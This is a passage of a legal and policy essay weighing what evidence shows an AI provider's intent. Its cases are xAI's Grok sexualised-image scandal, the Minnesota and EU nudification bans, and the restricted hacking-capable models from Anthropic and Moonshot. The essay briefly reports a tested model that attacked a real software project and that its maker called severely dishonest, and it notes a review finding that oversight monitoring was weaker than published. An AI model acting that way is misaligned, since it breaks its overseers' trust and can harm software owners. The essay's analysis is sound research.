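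Other rulings have made Section 230 less useful to defendants. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* criticises the decision because the law's main benefit had been to end weak cases early. If more cases survive their first months, more plaintiffs will obtain the emails and usage data that can show what a company intended. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google also failed in July to escape a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI.

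Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI and a victim's widow are arguing about the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech will find it hard to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided them. It could avoid the contradiction by relying on its customers' right to receive information.

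### When failing to act is evidence

Megaupload had to look for pirated films among about 200 million files, whereas the provider of an image generator can check each picture before anyone receives it. Failing to act is therefore often stronger evidence against an AI provider than it was against a file host, but how much stronger depends on how burdensome acting would have been.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 providers that want a certain misuse would leave out a filter against it. If the filter is accurate and cheap to run, perhaps 5 of every 100 honest providers would also leave it out, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. If it is expensive to run or blocks many harmless requests, perhaps 50 of every 100 honest providers would leave it out, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The reviewer should count harm to wrongly blocked customers, such as nurses asking about lethal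 doses, as a drawback of the filter even if it needs little computing.

General knowledge of misuse has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of intent, because every large provider has it. Fewer companies know which customer was committing the fraud, or have a working filter that someone decided to leave off. Even then, inaction does not count as inducement in a civil copyright case after *Cox*.

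### Providers that see less

When a deployer builds a product on a model, the provider and the deployer each see part of what happens. The provider's system processes the requests and the deployer's standing instructions, which tell the model how to behave. The deployer knows who its customers are and what it promised them. For example, a security firm may hold signed contracts with every company whose network it tests, while the provider sees only a long series of attempted break-ins.

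The provider can often fix this by asking the deployer once for proof, which is easier than judging every request. If it never asks, it may be careless, or it may have thousands of small deployers and no practical way to check them. The standing instructions can be better evidence. If they tell the model never to mention that the people in the photographs are real, they are strong evidence of the deployer's intent, but little evidence of the provider's until somebody there reads them.

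Some business customers have contracts under which the provider deletes each exchange once the model has answered. The model still processes the request, and a classifier can still block it, but no employee can read it later. As with other retention policies, the timing is better evidence of intent than the deletion itself. If a sales manager offered a customer such a contract the week after investigators had asked to see that customer's conversations, the offer would look like a deliberate step to avoid confirming suspected wrongdoing.

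Encryption limits an AI provider less than a storage company. Mega could store files it couldn't read, but a model normally needs readable text to produce an answer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes AI requests on servers designed so that even Apple's staff can't see the requests. A classifier could run inside such a system and block a request without revealing its contents to anyone.

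A company that lets people download its model can't see what they do with it on their own computers. Like Sony with its video recorders, it gives up control when it hands over the product, so evidence of its intent has to come from what it did beforehand and what it says in public. Stability AI released the first version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter for sexual images that users could easily remove. For version 2.0, it removed most such images from the training data, which is much harder for users to undo. A few weeks later it loosened the criteria for removal, saying that they had also excluded many harmless pictures of people. A reviewer could test that explanation by examining the images the company put back.

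### Whether the law rewards not looking

American courts faced this problem before Section 230. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge cleared an online service of libel because it hadn't reviewed what it carried. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated another service as a publisher because it screened its users' messages. Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to review content, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that incentive.

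Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, argues that *Bouck* brings back the incentive not to review, because it penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review. That is a fair criticism of what Seeborg said about the review system. But he also suggested that Meta might have acquired knowledge when the scammers typed their requests. That theory gives companies no incentive to cancel their reviews, but only because it attributes far too much knowledge to everyone.

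The doctrine of wilful blindness removes only some of the reward for not monitoring customers. It applies to a company that switches off a monitor to avoid what it is about to reveal, but not clearly to one that never built a monitor, because that company may have formed no belief about any particular customer and taken no step to avoid confirming one.

US law on child abuse material shows one way to handle this. An online service that learns of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to do so. The statute expressly does not require services to search for such material. Another provision protects them from most lawsuits over their reports. A company that chooses to search must therefore report what it finds, but runs little legal risk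 by reporting it.

Congress had a constitutional reason for stopping there. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could ask judges to exclude evidence the companies had found without a warrant. Courts already disagree about automated matches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened the files. The Ninth Circuit held that a police officer needed a warrant to open them. The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite result on similar facts in *United States v. Reddick* (2018). These cases concern searches, not corporate knowledge, but it mattered in *Wilson* that no one at Google had viewed the files.

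The compromise works best where companies have other reasons to search, such as their reputation and their advertisers. It is less suitable for a small image service whose customers don't want to be asked questions. A reviewer should compare such a service with its competitors. If they scan for abuse with inexpensive tools that the service considered and rejected, its ignorance counts against it, though more as evidence of recklessness than of purpose.

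The law can prevent even a careful company from checking whether its model can produce sexual images of children, because a tester may have to produce one to find out, which can itself be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this. Until a country has such a rule, a provider's failure to run the most direct test is poor evidence that it didn't want to know the answer.

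## Apply the questions to Grok's image tools and to restricted hacking-capable models

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. A sister company of xAI runs Musk's social network, X. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to make very large numbers of sexual pictures of women and children. Several US states, a city and some victims accuse xAI of welcoming this, while the company blames users who broke its rules.

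There are three main explanations for what xAI did. The company may have wanted people to make these pictures, which would be purpose. It may have expected or noticed them and not cared enough to stop them, which a court might treat as knowledge or recklessness. Or it may have released its tools too quickly to think about abuse, which would be at most negligence.

### From "spicy mode" to an image editor on X

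On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates images and short videos. Users could animate a picture from the tool with one of four options, including one called "Spicy". The Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted a since-deleted post in which an xAI employee announced "a spicy mode that can do nudity". On 15 August a coalition of fifteen groups, led by the federation, asked law-enforcement offices to investigate. According to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), Grok Imagine was then a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

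xAI built image editing into X itself in December, on the 29th according to The Independent. A user could tag Grok's account under a stranger's photograph, ask for a change and get the edited picture as a public reply. Many people asked Grok to edit photographs of women to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026).

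On 8 or 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on the platform from putting real people in revealing clothes. Journalists reported the next day that the separate Grok app would still undress real people.

### The letter and the lawsuits

Later in January, 35 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to xAI. They demanded that it make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and child abuse material, delete what already existed, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content (Oklahoma Attorney General's Office, *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children*, 2026). The Washington State Attorney General's Office quotes the letter's warning that the ability to make such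 images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". The letter was not a lawsuit, and no court has weighed its claims.

Victims had begun to sue by then. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes a 23 January class action that alleges xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to capitalise on it. Baltimore sued on 24 March under its consumer-protection ordinance.

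In July two more plaintiffs joined a class action started by three women, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). One is a girl who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images of her. The plaintiffs say that offenders chose Grok because its restrictions were looser. If so, that is good evidence of what attracts offenders to Grok, but weak evidence of why xAI made it less restrictive. Traffickers' preference for certain rifles was weak evidence against the gun makers in the same way.

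Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reused abusive images from Grok to train it. This could be much stronger evidence of intent, but companies often collect training data automatically, so the plaintiffs would need to show that someone chose these images or learned they were there and kept them.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate consumer-protection suits on 23 November 2026. The defendants include X Corp. and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the states allege the company profited from the feature. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per wilful violation in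 Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

Both states draw heavily on investigations by news outlets, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Their claims about the company's motives are therefore mostly inferences from its products and public statements, much as the prosecutors' claims about Megaupload would have been without the emails.

### What the image counts show

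The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. At that rate, Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate that 23,000 of them appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds.

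Sampling error has little effect on the larger number, because a random sample of this size should be within about 0.7 percentage points of the true share. But the estimate of 23,000 out of 4.6 million rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the software wrongly labelled one image in every thousand as a sexualised child, those errors would make up a fifth of the estimate. Having people check the 100 or so images would remove most of that uncertainty.

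The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. It counted only images of women over nine days, so its lower figure doesn't contradict CCDH's. (Baltimore wrongly describes the newspaper's figure as covering real women, men and children.) Neither estimate measures consent. Some of the pictures must have shown invented people or the users themselves, possibly including Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

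Even with these limits, the counts are strong evidence of what xAI could have known. Around two thirds of what people made with Grok's image tools on X was sexual, and it appeared in public under Grok's name. Any employee who looked at fifty of the pictures would have noticed how many were sexual. The proportion would be far smaller across everything Grok does for the 117 million people who, according to Oregon, use its AI features each month.

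Oregon also cites reports to the national clearing house for child abuse material. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) gives the combined total for xAI and X as 116,850 in December and 220,234 in January. As with OpenAI's reports, the rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both. More awkwardly for xAI, Oregon says that the company had submitted more than 135,000 reports from 2025 onwards, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information. An overworked team might send incomplete reports, but so might a company that cared only about being able to say it had reported. If the clearing house told xAI what was missing and the reports didn't improve, overwork becomes a poor explanation.

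### Instructions and missing safeguards

Spicy mode is good evidence that xAI wanted to sell sexual content, but much weaker evidence that it wanted sexual pictures of people who had not consented, since a business can lawfully sell pornography depicting invented adults. Spicy mode was also an option in the August video tool, while the surge came from the photo editor on X. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, as saying that the company considered its lack of safety measures a feature and promoted it as "spicy mode". Rayfield may be right about the company's attitude, but he treats the video option and the photo editor as one feature.

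Virginia relies partly on Grok's standing instructions, which xAI published. They told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Each line has an innocent explanation. Chatbots annoy customers by refusing harmless requests, and people often call adult women girls. A company with a bad purpose would also have had reason to keep the instructions secret.

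But whoever wrote the line about teenagers had evidently thought about requests that might involve minors, and had told the model not to treat the word as a warning. This is some evidence that someone at xAI noticed a risk and accepted it. It is more serious if the instruction applied to photo editing, where a wrong guess about age harms a real child, than if it applied only to written answers.

Oregon lists several safeguards that it calls industry standards: adequate testing before release, filters on requests and finished pictures, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how users get around restrictions. Virginia adds that most major AI developers had designed their products so that people couldn't make sexualised images with them. If these comparisons are accurate, honest providers seldom release an image tool the way xAI released Grok's, and the missing filters are strong evidence against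 xAI. But an indifferent company would leave out these filters about as often as one that wanted abuse, so their absence does little to show whether xAI wanted abuse or was indifferent to it.

Oregon also alleges that the company failed to deploy safeguards, while Virginia alleges that it "stripped out" safeguards. The difference matters because a rushed team can forget to build a filter, but removing one takes a decision. An obvious place to look for such a decision is the friction for real photographs in the August app. If managers dropped that friction from the X version because it put users off, they gave up an existing protection to gain users. If engineers wrote the editor on X separately and never copied the friction over, haste may still explain the omission.

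### Musk's posts and an engineer's account

Baltimore treats Musk's bikini picture as marketing. It alleges that Grok made about 300,000 images in the nine days before he posted it and nearly 600,000 a day afterwards. But the photo editor had been available for only two of those nine days, so the new feature may have caused most of the increase. Baltimore also dates all three million sexualised images to after the post, although CCDH's count began two days before it. Hourly figures from 29 to 31 December would show how far the trend had spread before the post.

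The picture was of Musk himself, so by posting it he was not asking anyone to undress strangers. He also shared an image of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top, and answered comments with laughing emojis. An owner who knew only that people were making silly pictures might have done the same. But if an employee had already told him by 31 December that users were undressing women and girls, his posts would be much stronger evidence that he was encouraging this, or at least that he didn't care.

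Some of Baltimore's other quotations are less useful than they seem. The city says that xAI admitted "lapses in safeguards" on 2 January, but the admission came from Grok's own account. One of the cited posts ends with "(214 chars)", which looks like a chatbot's note on the length of its answer. If Grok generated these posts, they aren't evidence of what anybody at xAI knew, and the assurance that there were only "isolated cases" doesn't help the defence either. Baltimore also quotes a promise that Spicy mode did not accept photographs of real people, but the complaint doesn't show that the website it came from belongs to xAI. If it doesn't, the promise isn't evidence that xAI lied.

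The fullest inside account comes from Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed in September 2025 and who is suing for retaliation. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in June, xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba called AI safety "useless" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one. Kim alleges that he complained in December 2024, after xAI had released an image model, that safety lacked resources, and that most of the safety team left after his dismissal.

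If this is accurate, it is evidence of recklessness. A manager who thinks safety is useless does not necessarily want anyone to abuse the product, but he is unlikely to delay a launch to prevent abuse. Kim also says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and had to intervene when Ba tried to avoid a test that European rules required. This counts against the claim that Musk wanted the images.

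Kim has an interest in winning, and his case depends on Ba having defied Musk. His warnings mainly concerned weapons and racial bias, and he left three months before the photo editor appeared on X. He may be a good witness on the company's attitude to safety, but he can't explain why this feature launched as it did.

SpaceX's later IPO filing is weak evidence of what xAI wanted months earlier. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX warned investors that the mode could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. The company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could stem from the complaints about Grok. The warning proves that SpaceX knew of the danger when it filed, but lawyers list every risk they can think of before a company sells shares.

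### The paywall and the later limits

xAI had some warning before the surge. The August request for an investigation was public more than four months before the photo editor appeared on X, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office later called the users' behaviour "all too predictable". The fifteen groups had written to law enforcement, though, so a reviewer would need to find out whether anyone at xAI read the request.

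Once the abuse began, xAI took ten or eleven days to restrict image editing and sixteen to announce limits on undressing people. At CCDH's rate, Grok produced about 270,000 more sexualised images each day. xAI could have switched the editor off while engineers built a good filter, which takes time. Some delay is understandable over New Year, and haste could reasonably explain the first day or two, but it is a bad explanation for the second week, when newspapers and governments were complaining.

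Critics find the move to paying subscribers most damning. Baltimore alleges that when free users asked for sexualised edits, Grok replied that they could "subscribe to unlock these features" and gave a link. Virginia says that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Charging only for undressing people would have been very strong evidence of purpose, but xAI put all image generation and editing on X behind the subscription, including harmless requests such as cartoons of dogs. Requiring payment also quickly reduces the number of users and leaves a billing record that can help police identify an offender.

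Baltimore itself alleges that people without an X subscription could still make these pictures in Grok's separate app. That makes it harder to believe that xAI was trying to sell them, because a company that wanted to charge for undressing people in pictures would have closed the free route. It weakens the innocent explanation just as much, because a company that wanted to end the abuse would have closed that route too. xAI's actions make most sense if its main concern was to reduce the number of embarrassing pictures on its public website.

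The limits of 14 January are better evidence in the company's favour because they targeted the harmful edits. The Illinois Attorney General's Office acknowledges that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume of these edits, though the attorneys general wanted proof that the improvement would last. Also on 14 January, Musk wrote that, with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". xAI's written policy already banned pornographic likenesses of people, so he was restating a rule that had not been working in the product for two weeks.

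Virginia calls X's announcement of these limits misleading because the app and website still worked. The wording Silverman reports referred only to Grok's account on X. Like the messages about Megaupload's removal tool, it could be accurate about one means of access and still give a false impression of the others. Whether it was deceptive depends on what its drafters knew about the app. Oregon cites later tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images, and Popular AI notes that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

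The company answered the suits by saying that it had acted promptly, and that people had made this material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that classifiers screen every request and check every picture. Circumvention may account for some of the worst images, but it does not convincingly explain three million pictures in eleven days, when users could ask for an edit in a public reply. The account of the classifiers may be accurate for the system in November 2026. The company also condemned "explicit" images of real people, a narrower category than the "sexualised" images CCDH counted. A picture of a woman in a bikini that she never wore may be sexualised without being explicit.

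### Records that could settle the question

On the public evidence, indifference best explains xAI's conduct as a whole. Haste could explain why the company launched without filters, but not why it left the app open in mid-January. The argument that abuse was xAI's purpose still depends mostly on Musk's jokes and on marketing for sexual content that could be lawful. Even Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses the company of having "prioritized growth and engagement over safety" (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*), which describes indifference better than a wish for abuse.

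Internal records could change this judgement in either direction.

| Record | Would suggest purpose | Would suggest indifference | Would suggest haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch review of the photo editor on X | Staff counted on undressing requests to attract users | Staff predicted the requests and launched anyway | Nobody considered them |
| History of the limits on real photographs | Managers removed them to attract these users | Managers removed them because they slowed everyone down | Engineers never copied them to X |
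| Messages from 29 December to 8 January | Managers told staff to keep the edits popular | Managers read complaints and waited | Staff started on a fix at once |
| Discussion of the paywall | A forecast of sales to people who wanted the edits | A plan to quiet critics and leave the app alone | A temporary measure until a filter was ready |

Subscription data would also help. If many people joined X's paid service between 8 and 14 January, used it mainly for sexual edits and cancelled when the new limits arrived, the company profited from abuse, whatever it intended. If managers watched those sales and delayed the limits because of them, that would be strong evidence of purpose.

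### Models that can find and exploit software flaws

Skill at finding weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break into it. Building a model with this skill therefore reveals almost nothing about what a provider wants customers to do, but the provider's later conduct is more informative.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

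Anthropic and xAI both restricted access, but they used different criteria and acted at different times. Anthropic had already caught criminals and a suspected state group misusing its coding tool in 2025, and it restricted the stronger model before release to particular organisations chosen for a defensive task. xAI added a paywall after the pictures had spread, and being willing to pay doesn't make someone less likely to be an abuser.

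A company could exaggerate a model's danger to advertise its power, so Anthropic's stated reason is worth checking. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction therefore had a real basis, even if it also brought good publicity.

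The usage data are mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of these flaws had been repaired. That is disappointing for a defensive programme, but maintainers have to write or approve the repairs, and many of them are volunteers. Telling them about the flaws fits a defensive purpose, since a provider that wanted break-ins would have little reason to do so.

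In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, one of these restricted models, with its hacking safeguards switched off. The model attacked a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Publishing such an assessment makes a company's product look worse, so it is mild evidence of good faith, although the incident itself doesn't show whether Anthropic wants its customers to hack.

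The Chinese company Moonshot chose a different safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

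The reduction matters more than it would for a model that stays on its maker's servers, because on 4 November Moonshot published this model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. As with Stable Diffusion 2.0, users can't easily undo a gap in the training data, although someone with enough skill can train the model further on what Moonshot removed.

### When cost is evidence against intent

A safeguard is evidence against bad intent when it costs a provider that wants misuse more than it costs an honest one. Terms of use cost both nothing, and a filter that makes every request slightly more expensive to process may cost both the same. But limiting a hacking-capable model to organisations the provider has checked would cost a malicious provider more, because it excludes the customers that provider wants.

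Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of every 100 honest providers would hold back a profitable model because of its hacking ability, but only 3 of every 100 providers that wanted criminal customers would. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so a reviewer who had put the chance of bad intent at 20 per cent should lower it to about 2.4 per cent. Now suppose that 90 of every 100 honest providers and 80 of every 100 of the others would add a simple filter for obvious phrases. That ratio is about 0.9, which would lower the reviewer's original 20 per cent only to about 18 per cent.

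The same figures imply that not making the sacrifice is only weak evidence of malicious intent. In this example, 70 honest providers and 97 malicious ones would release the model to everyone, a ratio of about 1.4. An ordinary commercial release of a coding model is therefore much weaker evidence against its maker than the missing image filters are against xAI, since most competitors reportedly had such filters.

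The reviewer should subtract what the provider gained from the safeguard. A restricted launch can make a model seem impressive, flatter the organisations that get access, and please regulators. The provider may also lose nothing by restricting access if it lacks the computers to serve everyone. Internal forecasts from before the decision would show how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose by withholding Mythos Preview, and whether it would have had to limit access anyway. For Fable 5, the loss was probably smaller, since a request that goes to a weaker model can still earn money. Moonshot's loss also seems to have been modest. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first among models with public weights on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

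A safeguard's cost is also little indication of whether it works. A cynical provider's cheap filter may succeed where an honest provider's expensive one fails. The honest provider is less likely to have a bad purpose, but its failed filter doesn't make its customers' victims any safer, and a court could still find it careless.

### Telling a real safeguard from one kept for show

A company that wants to appear safe will usually protect the part that outsiders can see, so its list of exceptions is a good place for a reviewer to start. Suppose a provider blocks requests to attack computer networks but exempts 200 business accounts. The safeguard works as intended if those accounts belong to security firms that have produced contracts with the networks' owners. If they belong to the provider's 200 highest-spending customers, it mainly stops people who bring in little revenue. There was a good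 reason to switch safeguards off in the UK test, so the reviewer needs to know who received an exception and why before treating it as suspicious.

Staff who want a safeguard to work will also measure how often it fails. They need to know how many harmful requests get through, how many legitimate security workers it blocks, and whether a change improved either number. A provider that has advertised a filter for a year without collecting any of this data may be disorganised, but it can't have cared much whether the filter worked. If it did collect the figures and managers refused every inexpensive improvement, it begins to look as if the provider kept the filter only for appearances.

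An outside test is better than the company's description. Anyone can now measure the hacking ability of the Kimi model that Moonshot released and confirm or refute the 81 per cent figure. The 90.5 figure is harder to check because it presumably describes a version that Moonshot never released. An evaluator would need access to that version, or to the training records, to confirm that removing material caused the drop from 90.5 to 81.

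Access of this kind can change a reviewer's conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of acting catastrophically against people's wishes. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR broadly agreed about the level of risk, but examples left out of the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Although the review covered the models' own conduct rather than customers who hack, a reviewer who relies on a provider's public account of its misuse filters could be misled in the same way.

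## Check whether the law requires intent at all

If indifference best explains xAI's conduct, a prosecutor who had to prove purpose would probably lose a case over Grok's pictures. Several newer rules hold a company responsible for what its product does, or for the safeguards it lacks, regardless of intent. A reviewer should look for such a rule before spending months reviewing emails and usage data.

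### Minnesota's ban

"Nudifying" a photograph roughly means turning a picture of a clothed person into a realistic picture of their naked body. Minnesota banned services that do this from 1 August 2026, with only one legislator voting against the law. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video. A picture counts if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person shown.

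The text of Minnesota's nudification ban does not mention knowledge or intent. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI calls this strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable without proof that it knew, intended or was careless. In an interview with MPR News (*First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), the First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff read the law the same way and added that a company could be liable even if it had tried to prevent the picture from being made, and even if the person in it had consented. The word "allow" gives companies some room to argue otherwise, since we wouldn't normally say that a shopkeeper allows thefts he has done his best to stop. But a court that accepted this argument would be adding a test of fault that the legislators left out.

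The law has no exemption for general-purpose tools. It exempts only services that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial use of individual skill and judgement in shaping the result. Spending an afternoon painting a body onto a photograph probably meets that definition, but typing five words into an image generator does not. A generator's many lawful uses would protect it under the tailored-service test in copyright, but not under this law.

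The definition of an intimate part is also wider than the word "nudification" suggests. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that it includes the inner thigh. A sportswear shop's website might show customers how they would look in running shorts. If a man uploads a photograph of himself in trousers and the site returns a realistic picture that includes his inner thighs, the law, read literally, makes the shop liable for up to $500,000, even though he asked for the picture and nobody was hurt. The attorney general would surely not pursue the shop, but the shop's lawyers might not want to rely on that.

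The $500,000 maximum applies to each unlawful access, download or use. People shown in the pictures can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts far more speech than necessary and could cover swimwear, shirtless men and satire. Its example was an AI picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 banned images could owe $50 billion.

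xAI also cited its own enforcement, saying that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Under a strict-liability rule these efforts are no defence. They could still persuade a judge to set a fine well below the maximum, though the figures don't show what share of the abuse xAI caught.

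The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) that the ban regulates a feature of a tool, not speech, and that if anyone is speaking, it is xAI's users. It added that many of the banned pictures, such as those of child abuse, have no constitutional protection, and that parody falls outside the ban because no reasonable person would believe it. The parody point probably deals with the sumo wrestlers, but it doesn't help the sportswear shop, whose picture is meant to be believable.

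The argument that only users speak could also weaken the state's case. If the user alone is responsible for the picture, xAI can argue that the picture is information provided by someone else, so Section 230 protects the company. Minnesota's law expressly leaves Section 230 as it is.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. California* (1959) helps xAI. A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for keeping obscene books in their shops, whether or not they knew the books' contents. The Court struck it down because sellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books too. xAI told the Minnesota court that it would suspend features for users in the state, which is the same kind of loss.

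But Minnesota's penalties are civil, and an image service can check every picture automatically before delivering it, whereas a bookseller can't read every book. How far *Smith* applies may therefore depend on how accurate the check is. If the service can catch nearly all the banned pictures only by blocking every beach photograph too, it is in much the same position as the bookseller.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes him as saying that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the public interest favoured the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss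 whether xAI was likely to win the case, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex". His ruling is therefore very weak evidence that strict liability is constitutional here.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put Minnesota's nudification law on hold while the challenge continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. The judges may have doubted that a state can punish a company without proof of fault, or may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

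Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the appeal over Minnesota's deepfake law may settle what state of mind makes AI companies liable. The US Justice Department filed a statement in August, taking no side on whether to block the law but arguing that it goes further than federal law. It does, since the main federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, punishes people who knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them on request.

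### The European Union's ban

The European Union has banned similar systems since 2 December 2026, through an amendment to its AI Act. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the main wording, which prohibits selling, operating or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. On this wording alone, any image model able to make such a picture might seem illegal.

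The conditions for providers make the ban much narrower. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a provider breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make these pictures, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, describes the test in nearly the same terms. A provider therefore doesn't break the rule just because its system can make the pictures.

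"Intended purpose" is easier to prove under the AI Act than purpose is in a criminal trial. The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A regulator who finds the slogan "undress any girl" on a website doesn't need to find out what its founder privately wanted. An operator could rewrite the page to say the tool is for fashion designers, but the regulator could then point to the missing safeguards.

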